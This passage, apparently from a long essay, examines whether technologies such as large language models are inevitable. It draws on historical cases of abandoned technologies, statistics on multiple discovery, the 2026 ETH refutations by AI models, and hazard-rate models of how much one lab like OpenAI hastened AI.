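People may pay to develop a technology because they expect an advantage from it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds this idea in a 1993 paper by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. Vinge thought this competition, together with accelerating technology and machines that improve themselves, made a radical transformation of humanity inevitable. Fisher and Severini contrast his position with a weaker one held by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks such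 a transformation is likely, but only if technology keeps developing as it has and superintelligence turns out to be feasible.

An expected advantage motivates only people who believe in it. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is false. If so, a few persuasive people could create some of the competition that later looks unavoidable.

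Drago thinks that people advanced modern AI at several points without a clear commercial reason. Google published the transformer design when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI's first donors didn't expect a return, and according to Drago, most people at OpenAI didn't believe that ChatGPT would succeed. He also claims that these choices brought general AI decades closer, but the claim has little support because he doesn't estimate what other labs would have done in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues cite the short wait between sufficient computing power and GPT-4 as evidence that a technology arrives once its prerequisites exist. But OpenAI built GPT-4, so the wait may have been short because of the choices Drago describes.

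### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

Barnett and colleagues support the fourth premise with examples of failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but couldn't hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a government back door, but the effort collapsed within five years.

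The technology already existed in all three cases, which makes them good evidence that governments struggle to stop people from copying something that works, but much weaker evidence that governments or inventors can't keep the first version from appearing.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collected cases of technologies that arrived late or not at all, even though their prerequisites seemed to exist. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, in 1733. People in England did not pursue mechanized sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The Soviet Union canceled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Neural networks may have been delayed by decades because early hardware and funding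 favored a rival approach to AI based on symbols and explicit rules.

Other cases are military. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas also cites a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. Historians dispute how complete that ban was, but even a partial one is what we would expect from Dafoe's mechanism in a country at peace and largely closed to foreigners.

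Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but he cautions that many of them need much more analysis. The causes are often unclear. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who found gasoline cars more masculine, but the limits of the batteries may explain most of it. Some of the other projects were too expensive or might never have worked. Maas also warns against undercounting, because people remember the weapons that appeared and forget the ones that didn't, and they tend to assume afterwards that any abandoned technology was never viable. There is no list of every technology that was ever feasible, so nobody can say what share was never built.

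Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because the countries that tried to build them can be counted. Barnett and colleagues call them the true test, since nothing else can do what nuclear weapons do. According to Maas, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so at least 22 programs ended without a lasting arsenal. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that states can't give up a technology with an overwhelming military advantage, although some of the states that gave up nuclear weapons programs could rely on an ally's weapons instead.

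The atomic bomb exists because it took only one government to build it. Suppose that each of 31 governments had a 75% chance of abandoning its program, independently of the others. The chance that all 31 would abandon their programs is about one in 7,500. With only four governments, it is about 32%. Real governments watch and imitate one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of capable builders matters. Far fewer organizations could probably have built large language models in 2019 than in 2026.

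### Human cloning and nuclear power

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples and admit that one of them, human cloning, looks genuine. They answer that a country that cloned people would wait many decades, perhaps centuries, for any real competitive advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. The world's restraint so far is therefore weak evidence that countries would forgo a technology with quicker benefits.

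In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts counts cloning and human genetic modification among the technologies that have substantial economic value but that people hold back for safety or ethical reasons. Countries barely pursue them, even though they have no explicit agreement and might become more competitive if they did. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him.

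The slow payoff plausibly explains part of why nobody has cloned a person, since a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else. But moral disgust and legal bans would also explain it, and we can't separate these causes using this case. A better test would be a technology that people badly want now but regulators block, and Grace gives an example. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Those vaccines might not have worked, but the ban kept researchers from finding out.

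The defense is different for nuclear power, which Barnett and colleagues say was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams can do the same job at a similar price. This seems largely right as an explanation of why countries could afford to restrict it. Nuclear power is also a weaker counterexample than critics of inevitability sometimes suggest, because it did arrive. American opposition and regulation nearly ended the construction of new plants, but reactors still supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity. France gets most of its electricity from them. Political choices greatly affected how much nuclear power each country built, but had much less effect on whether the technology existed.

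Drago replies that substitutes often result from choices too. Fossil fuels had no good alternative for a long time, but governments and investors paid for wind and solar power while they were still uncompetitive, and now both compete on cost. The same reasoning would apply to AI if engineers could build tools for workers that were nearly as productive as agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues don't think they can. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, but a manufacturer can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The argument is reasonable for cleaning, but they extend it to virtually every job without examining any others.

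With both exceptions, the claim covers only technologies that bring benefits quickly and have no good substitute. Drago objects that this is much narrower than the original claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. A narrower claim can still be true and important, but testing it requires judging which technologies qualify before knowing whether anyone built them. Otherwise its defenders can dismiss any abandoned technology, in hindsight, as not valuable enough.

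Whether AI meets the condition depends on the date. In 2015, a lab that could offer its donors no product and no return had no quick payoff. By 2026, the companies at the frontier were earning tens of billions of dollars a year. Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Writing a few months before ChatGPT appeared, he judged these features absent or weak in AI, and the first is certainly weaker now. The argument from incentives is therefore much stronger for AI after ChatGPT than it was when OpenAI was founded.

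### How much a delay can matter

Barnett and colleagues say that resistance will "only delay the inevitable," but some delays do great harm. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. No government banned the penicillin it produced, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930, and at that rate more than three million died during those eleven years, though nobody knows how many of them penicillin would have saved.

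How an inevitable event happens can matter as much as when it happens. *Water Above the Ocean* uses the end of British rule as an example. Even if Britain was bound to lose its colonies, Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

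## What multiple discovery shows

Mexico and Spain give us only one rough comparison. Multiple discovery gives us hundreds of smaller ones, and for more than a century people have cited them as evidence that discoveries come when the conditions for them are in place. Heilbroner gave simultaneous invention as one reason to believe that technologies develop in a fixed sequence. Bell and Gray developed the telephone separately, so the argument goes that we would have had it without Bell, and by the same reasoning that we would have had GPT-3 without OpenAI.

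Sociologists call a discovery that more than one person or group made independently a multiple. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or group is known to have made. A multiple is good evidence that someone else would have made that discovery if the first discoverer had not. Multiples are evidence about discoveries in general only if they are common among all discoveries, and the people who first collected them did not check whether they were.

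### From 148 cases to a general claim

"Are inventions inevitable?", published in 1922 by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. The best known include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the light bulb, which inventors in the United States, Britain and Russia each claimed. The economist Matt Clancy writes in *How common is independent discovery?* that people draw up such lists to show that an idea close to existing knowledge will probably occur to several people at once. On this view, somebody else would have found relativity if Einstein had died as a child.

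In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) used a larger collection of 264 cases to make a much stronger claim, that every scientific discovery is potentially a multiple and that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation." Scientists usually stop working on a problem when they read that somebody else has solved it, so a discovery that several others were close to making can look like the work of one person. Merton fairly called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible," since any singleton can be explained as a multiple that publication interrupted.

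Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) warned that the "inevitability" of multiple discoveries held only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. If one co-discoverer had failed, we know another would have succeeded, because another did. But historians rarely know how many people tried to solve a problem and failed, so they can't say how many capable people must work on it before a solution becomes likely within a given time. Merton concluded that a funding agency that pays only one team per problem, to avoid waste, may turn a nearly certain discovery into one that is "anything but inevitable."

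Merton also gave weight to both lone genius and the spirit of the age. He thought other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them. The same could be true of a company like OpenAI. The other labs together might have done everything it did, even if no single lab would have.

### The multiples that chance would produce

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded men who each reach up at random for one of a thousand apples. Some men get an apple to themselves, some find another hand already on it, and many apples stay on the tree. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this picture from the late 1970s on, using a standard formula for counting rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution. If people make each possible discovery λ times on average, the share of discoveries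 that they make exactly k times is

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

With a mean of one (λ = 1), P(0) and P(1) are both e^(−1), or about 37%. The remaining 26% are multiples. The table applies these shares to a thousand possible discoveries and shows the results next to the cases on Merton's list.

| Times made | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 368 | Not counted |
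| Once | 368 | Not counted |
| Twice | 184 | 179 |
| Three times | 61 | 51 |
| Four times | 15 | 17 |
| Five times or more | 4 | 17 |

The fit is close except in the last row. The men are blindfolded, and nothing in the model makes a discovery more likely once the field is ready for it. Even so, about 42% of the discoveries that somebody makes are multiples, and a historian living in this world could compile a long list of them. If the historian then concluded that discoveries were inevitable, the conclusion would be false for the more than a third of possible discoveries that nobody ever makes. Individuals in the model are also not always replaceable, since someone who has just made a discovery has a 37% chance of being the only person who will.

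Merton's list can also be used to estimate the mean. In a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the ratio of triples to pairs is λ/3. Merton's list has 51 triples and 179 pairs, which gives a mean of about 0.85 and leaves 43% of possible discoveries unmade. For people to make 95% of them, the mean would have to be 3, and triples would be as common as pairs, but the list has more than three times as many pairs as triples.

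An inevitabilist can reasonably object that publication lowers the count. If the third and fourth teams give up when they read the first team's paper, a list will have too many pairs, and the true mean will be higher than the list suggests. The 37% is also weak because it comes from the formula, not from observation. Simonton later simulated six versions of the process, some of which let researchers hear about each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same spread of pairs, triples and so on, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes. The chance model therefore doesn't establish that a third of discoveries go unmade, but it does show that the same list of multiples is compatible with very different numbers of missing discoveries, so inevitability can't be inferred from the list.

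### Whether the discoverers found the same thing, and found it separately

Clancy objects that the compilers of these lists never surveyed discoveries in general, so the lists show that multiple discovery can happen but not how often. Merton's point about interrupted work is the natural reply, and Clancy reports some evidence for it. From 2000, the US patent office published most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent, which can take years. Later applications that infringed on pending ones then fell by 5–15%. Some inventors had evidently been duplicating work they didn't know about, and they stopped once they could read about it. But the effect is modest, and most singletons still look like real singletons.

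Another objection is that co-discoverers often discovered different things. Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. The usual example is the conservation of energy, a textbook case of multiple discovery. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined it closely and denied that it was a simultaneous discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, by the mathematician Robin Whitty (2018), quotes Kuhn's description of a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the experiments and concepts from which people soon put the theory together.

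Mathematics offers clearer cases, because a theorem is a definite statement that two people either proved or didn't. Whitty's most striking case is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions. They appeared in a posthumous work by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. Kuhn's objection therefore doesn't rule out all multiples, but it is a reason for caution about broadly defined ones. The claim that two labs each built a large language model is closer to the conservation of energy than to the Bernoulli numbers, because the two models may differ in every way that people care about.

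Seki and Bernoulli shared unusually little. The people who worked toward the conservation of energy had read much of the same science, lived among the same steam engines and, in the German-speaking countries, absorbed the same philosophy of nature. Whitty finds that many multiple discoveries in mathematics follow from a common "unlocking idea." Two mathematicians each proved the prime number theorem in 1896, following a plan Riemann had laid out in 1859. Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between primes in 2013, and both built on a breakthrough from 2005. The main contributors to Wedderburn's theorem on finite algebras were all at the same institution during the critical period.

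Inevitabilists can accept all of this and reply that common sources are what they mean by prerequisites, and that discoveries follow once the prerequisites exist. But this narrows their claim, because the class C in the working definition now includes only histories that contain the common source. If Riemann had not written his paper, we couldn't be sure that either proof of 1896 would have appeared, and the fact that there were two wouldn't make us any surer. Similarly, rival language models built on Google's transformer are evidence that such models were robust given the transformer, but they provide very little evidence about histories in which the transformer came five years later.

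Whitty also suggests that multiples become rarer when a proof needs "big machinery," long and difficult theories that few people have mastered. In 1998 Tom Fowler proved a conjecture about coloring networks with methods used by a small circle of specialists who coordinated their work. Whitty thinks the chance of a second proof that year was very remote. The analogy to frontier AI labs is loose, because their machinery is expensive rather than difficult to learn, and they compete instead of coordinating. But in both cases few people could have done the work, and Merton's warning about funding only one team applies.

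### How often researchers duplicate each other

Several researchers have tried to measure what share of all discoveries are multiples, rather than only listing examples. The shares collected in Clancy's review are low.

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. This supports Merton less than it seems to, because a career contains many projects. Only 1.2% said they had already been beaten to a result on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through their project, and doubles the figure to get a risk of roughly 2.5% per project. The survey depends on what scientists remembered and what they were willing to count as the same result, and they could not report rivals they had never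 heard of.

Hill and Stein had much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, where they usually stay confidential until publication. The archive therefore records finished work by teams who did not yet know that others had finished the same work. It is close to a census of the field, and it largely avoids the problem of interrupted multiples, at least for teams that had made a deposit. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of the proteins were multiples.

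Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in articles on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011, assuming that a new word usually marks an idea borrowed from another field. Of 3,488 words that caught on, 197 (5.6%) entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate of multiple discovery, because one author can use a new word in two papers, and guesses that the real figure is again about 2–3%.

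Michaël Bikard looks for pairs of articles that later papers keep citing side by side in one parenthesis, because such articles probably reported the same finding. His program found 10,927 of these "paper twins" in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The ratio of pairs to papers, less than 0.04%, is a poor estimate of how common twins are, because the program could recognize a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and the program could read the full text of at least three papers that cited both. The twins are more useful for studying why one of two similar ideas succeeds.

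Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States granted patents to the first to invent rather than the first to file, so the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years and gets 0.02%, even if every decision involved a true multiple. I would not read this as the rate at which inventors duplicate each other, since many would never file once a rival's product was on sale.

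Clancy also estimates that people reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over a later decade. The estimate is based on applications that the patent office rejected because an earlier patent already covered the invention. Some of those applicants were probably imitators who failed to disguise their copying, and Clancy hesitates to rely on the number.

In the Poisson model, a rate of 2.9% multiples among finished discoveries corresponds to a mean of about 0.06. A team that solved the structure of a typical protein therefore had about a 94% chance that no other team was about to deposit the same one. These figures cover only rivals who were close behind, not how long the world would have waited for a slower one. But as a description of what happens in science, Merton's claim is backwards, because singletons are the rule. What remains of his hypothesis is the part about potential multiples,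 which is much harder to test.

### Why important ideas have more backups

An average over all discoveries can mislead badly, because most papers and patents matter very little. Clancy's main finding is that ideas that people can recognize as important in advance attract far more potential discoverers than other ideas.

The best evidence again comes from proteins. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a structure would earn from facts any scientist could have known before starting, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins with higher predicted citations had more teams working on them. The most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that were multiples received 26 citations over the next five years, against 17 for the others. I give the predicted citations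 more weight than the actual ones, since a race between two teams might itself draw attention to a protein.

Other fields show the same pattern less clearly. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to say somebody had beaten them to a result, even after Hagstrom controlled for how many papers they had written. Valuable patents, judged by citations, renewal fees and lawsuits, are more likely than ordinary ones to block a later application.

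This explains why the famous lists are so persuasive even though the measured rates are so low. Well-known discoveries are disproportionately those that many people were pursuing. Clancy concludes that the main lines of development in science and technology are fairly robust, but the smaller branches are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them, and if those few give up, it may be a long time before anyone tries again.

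Large language models moved from one category toward the other. By 2023 it was obvious that a better chatbot would be worth a great deal of money, and if one team had missed a typical improvement, several others would probably have found it. In 2018 it took unusual confidence to believe that predicting the next word would lead to such a valuable product. The Baidu results suggest that some people outside OpenAI also believed in scale, and so that OpenAI was not alone in looking for something like GPT-2. Still, Clancy's finding supports the inevitabilist much more strongly for GPT-4's successors than for the early models that first made the importance of large language models obvious.

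### A long tail of breakthroughs

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) is the most ambitious recent attempt to defend Merton. Li, Lin and Wu wanted to find multiples among breakthroughs without reading the papers one by one. Simonton's list, the largest compiled by hand, took a decade to reach 1,434 cases.

Their tool is the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. For a given paper, let N_i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only its references. Then

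D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

If 70 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.6. Li and colleagues argue that a high score mostly means a paper has displaced its single most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. In support, they found that highly disruptive papers were in the same field as that reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairings.

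They then selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same reference. In one of their examples, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix and a paper by Franklin and Gosling from the same year both displaced Pauling and Corey's incorrect triple helix. In another, Turing and Church both reformulated Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

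The sizes of these groups had a long tail, with many small groups and a few far larger than a Poisson distribution would produce. Li and colleagues found the same shape in Merton's list, Simonton's list and 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. The last row of the table above shows a small example of this tail, with 17 large multiples where the formula predicts 4. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that he was right that scientific discoveries are inevitable.

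The long tail is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery, and the index can't detect whether the second team had read the first team's work. The double helix is an awkward example, because Watson and Crick had seen one of Franklin's X-ray images before they published. The data also include only breakthroughs that somebody made, so they can't show what share of possible breakthroughs never happened, and a claim of inevitability is largely about that share.

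A long tail makes inevitability less plausible for most discoveries. Suppose each possible discovery is still made once on average, but attention is uneven, so that a popular tenth are made 5.5 times on average and the rest 0.5 times. People then make more than 99% of the popular discoveries but never make about 61% of the others, and the share of all possible discoveries that go unmade rises from 37% to 55%. These numbers are invented, but for any given average, concentrating effort on a few problems leaves more of the rest untouched. This agrees with Clancy's picture of a robust trunk and fragile twigs, and it supports the word "inevitable" only for the trunk. Li and colleagues do accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, which is most of what a contingentist would want to say about OpenAI.

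### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted one of the central assumptions of theoretical computer science. This is about as clean a case of multiple discovery as the AI industry has produced, but it is hard to say how independent the two discoveries were.

The assumption concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions that each involve three on-off switches, the task is to determine whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every condition. With n switches there are 2^n settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is some constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case. A faster algorithm could make c small, but no single algorithm could get below every such c. In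 Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. The quantity log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, and ETH is false. The improvement sets in extremely late. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version of the algorithm that attains this bound simply tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

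According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its algorithm the same day. OpenAI's manuscript is dated October 25, and the company announced the result on October 26. Anthropic released its paper later, and a preprint site posted it on October 27. Both papers give the same bound on the running time.

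If those dates are right, neither model could have learned the proof from the other company's publication. In that sense the two results were independent and concurrent, as Anthropic describes them. But the matching dates are a reason to look for a common cause. ETH had gone unrefuted for 27 years. If two unconnected groups had each found the refutation on a random day in that period, the chance of both finding it on the same day would have been about one in 10,000.

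The obvious common cause is that both companies' models had become good enough at mathematics by that autumn, and both companies were trying them on famous open problems. An inevitabilist will say the theory predicts this pattern. ETH also fits Clancy's account of a discovery with many backups, since its importance was clear in advance. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed ETH or something stronger. Yet human researchers had known for decades that ETH was important without finding a refutation, so its importance was not enough to produce one until the models were capable of it.

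The two models also presumably learned from much the same published mathematics. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, some of them from 2024 and 2026, and one of the recent results could have been an unlocking idea of the kind Whitty describes. Each company also watches what the other attempts. A month earlier, OpenAI had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began that effort after its researchers heard rumors that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. From a rumor alone, a lab can learn where to direct its computing power and that the effort may succeed. Something similar could have happened with ETH.

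Two discoveries would be even less independent if both relied on the same AI model. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes another case from 2026, in which Seyoon Ragavan at MIT and a team of two professors in California solved the same open problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart. Both had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* reports that they took different approaches. But both discoveries might have come later if the model had been unavailable, and counting them as two would have hidden their shared dependence on it.

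The ETH refutations came from different models, and they are good evidence that by October 2026 the result no longer depended on either company alone. If OpenAI had closed that summer, Anthropic would very probably have refuted ETH anyway. The refutations are much weaker evidence about a history in which nobody founded OpenAI in 2015, because Anthropic grew out of OpenAI and might not have existed to make the second discovery.

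## How much sooner one lab makes a technology arrive

A multiple discovery is evidence that somebody else would have made the discovery, but it doesn't show how much later. The delay depends on how many other groups were trying and how likely each was to succeed. The simplest model gives each group a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that it hasn't already.

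### Removing one group out of five

Suppose n groups work independently on the same problem, each with the same constant hazard rate λ. Over a short period, the chance that some group succeeds is very nearly the sum of the separate chances, so the combined hazard rate is nλ. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−nλt), and the average wait for the first success is

1 / (nλ).

Five groups, each with a rate of 10% a year, have a combined rate of 50% a year and an average wait of 2 years. Four groups have a combined rate of 40% and an average wait of 2.5 years, so removing one group delays the technology by half a year on average.

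The 0.5-year estimate is right for someone who doesn't know which group will win. But suppose we know that group A won. The other four were still trying on the day A succeeded, and with constant hazard rates, the time they had already spent brought them no closer to success. Without A, the technology would therefore have arrived 2.5 years later on average.

The two answers are consistent. Before the race, each group has a one-in-five chance of winning. Removing the group that would have won delays the technology by 2.5 years, and removing any other group causes no delay, so the expected delay is a fifth of 2.5 years, or 0.5 years. With n equal groups, the delay from removing the known winner is always n times the expected delay from removing a group before the race.

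People can disagree about how much difference OpenAI made solely because they have different information. Someone estimating the effect of one more lab in December 2015 should have expected it to be fairly small. Someone who knows that OpenAI got to GPT-3 first should attribute a larger effect to it, even if both have the same opinion of the other labs. It would be unfair to judge the founders by the larger estimate unless they had good reason to expect to get there first.

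The groups are rarely equal. Suppose one has a hazard rate of 30% a year and the other four have 5% each. The combined rate is still 50% and the average wait 2 years, but without the strong group the rate falls to 20% and the wait rises to 5 years. Removing the strong group therefore causes an average delay of 3 years if we don't know which group won, and 5 years if we know that the strong group did. Counting labs would not reveal the difference between the two examples, since both have five groups.

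The table gives the probability that the technology has arrived by a given date, written P(E by t | C) in the working definition.

| | All five groups | One of five equal groups missing | The strong group missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 2 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Arrived within 5 years | 92% | 86% | 63% |
| Arrived within 10 years | 99% | 98% | 86% |

Losing one of five equal groups hardly affects whether the technology is inevitable within ten years. Without the strong group, however, the technology fails to arrive within that time in about one history out of seven.

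### What the hazard rates might be

Nobody has measured these rates for AI labs. Clancy derives rough ones for ordinary research from how rarely simultaneous discovery occurs. If a researcher drops an idea and there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54–67%. For an important idea, Clancy uses an illustrative 10% a year, which lowers that chance to 12%. Even the 10% rate implies an average wait of about ten years, which is a long time in computing.

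Clancy doubts that the hazard rate stays constant. A missed discovery may become easier as people fill in the knowledge around it, or harder as the field moves on and nobody returns to it. Language models seem much more likely to have become easier to discover, since chips kept getting cheaper. It takes about seven years before rivals are more likely than not to have succeeded if their combined hazard rate stays at 10% a year, but about two and a half if the rate starts at 10% and doubles every year.

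Uncertainty about the rate has the opposite effect. Suppose we know that a group won, and we think its rivals' combined rate was either 10% or 70% a year, with equal probability. The delay is 10 years in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the expected delay is 5.7 years. Using the average of the two rates, 40%, would give only 2.5 years. Someone who uses a single best guess for the rate will usually underestimate the average delay.

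### When the groups are not independent

If a lab is never founded, its staff work elsewhere. If they all join the other four groups and are just as productive there, the combined rate stays at 50% and there is no delay on average. If they are half as productive, the rate is 45% and the wait is 2.2 years instead of 2.5. Displaced staff therefore shorten the delay, though they might achieve less in a large company that doesn't believe in their project.

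Rivals also learn from one another. Suppose each of the four other groups has a rate of 10%, but would have only 8% without the fifth group's papers. Removing the fifth group then leaves a combined rate of 32% and an average wait of 3.1 years. A successful rival can also frighten managers into spending more, so removing it would lower the other groups' rates too. But a strong rival may put others off, as scientists often drop a problem when they expect to lose the race. Removing that rival would raise the other groups' rates and shorten the delay.

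Funding can matter most. Suppose only two groups are willing to work on an unproven idea, each succeeding at a rate of 10% a year. Once one of them shows that it works, investors pay for eight more groups, and all ten race to turn it into a product, again at a rate of 10% a year each. The demonstration takes 5 years on average and the product 1 more. Without one of the first two groups, the demonstration takes 10 years and the product 1.1, so the delay is about 5 years. Looking only at the ten groups in the final race would suggest an average delay of about six weeks from losing one. The number of groups competing in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of how much a single group mattered in 2015.

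When several labs disappear or slow down together, the technology is also delayed by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing two of five equal groups adds 1.3 years on average, while the delays from removing each one alone add up to 1 year.

### The hardware floor

Sometimes no group can build a technology until some input exists, however good the group's ideas are. For a large language model, that input is mainly computing power. A hardware floor is the earliest date at which enough computing power is available.

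A floor can make individual labs unimportant, but only if they can do the rest of the work while they wait. Suppose the necessary chips arrive in year 3. If nobody can make any progress before then, all the work starts three years later, and losing one of five equal groups still delays the technology by an average of half a year. If the groups can solve everything else in advance, at least one of them will probably be ready in year 3, and the average delay falls to less than four months. With the same advance work but chips arriving in year 10, the delay is about twelve days. For language models, researchers could do some of the work in advance. They could learn a good deal from small models, as OpenAI's scaling laws showed, but they had to train large ones to find out what those could do.

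Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as an example. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at that level became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They don't show the calculation, and OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.

A rough check suggests that the date is defensible but depends heavily on what "available" means. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's V100 chip, on sale from 2017, could perform up to about 125 trillion operations a second, and a large training run might achieve a third of that. At that rate, about 60,000 V100s would have needed three months. At about $10,000 each, they would have cost $600 million, roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the fiscal year to January 2019. The world therefore probably had enough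 chips by the end of 2018, if one buyer could have acquired a large share of them and made them work together. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, was about two and a half times as fast, so about 24,000 could have done the training in the same time.

The floor was therefore a price that kept falling, and when a lab could meet it depended on how much its backers would pay and on its methods. A team using the techniques of 2020 would probably have got a weaker model out of the same chips.

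Even if 2020 is exactly right, it is only the earliest such a model could have appeared, so a more aggressive OpenAI could have gained at most two years. The date doesn't limit how long the world would have waited without OpenAI, and Barnett and colleagues need such a limit to show that invention follows quickly once a technology becomes possible.

### The runner-up gap

The runner-up gap is the time between the first group's success and the second's. It equals the delay if the second group would have done the same work at the same speed without the first, because it would then have succeeded on the same day.

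The jet engine comes close to meeting this condition. Barnett and colleagues report that Hans von Ohain in Germany ran his first engine in March 1937 and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April, working independently. Without von Ohain, the first running jet engine would have arrived about a month later. But von Ohain's design flew in 1939, almost two years before Whittle's flew in 1941.

In most races, the second group knows about the first. If it copies the winner, or gets more money because of the winner's success, the gap between the two groups is shorter than the delay would have been without the winner. The winner may also have helped its rivals by publishing earlier results. For these reasons, the months between GPT-2 and Nvidia's larger model probably understate how long the delay would have been without OpenAI.

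Other effects make the gap too long. The runner-up may have given up when it heard that it had lost, or may have finished in private, as Google had with a chatbot it didn't release. The winner may have hired people who would have sped up the runner-up, or bought up supplies the runner-up needed. Without knowing how large all these effects were, we can't tell whether to lengthen the gap or shorten it.

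### The Soviet atomic bomb

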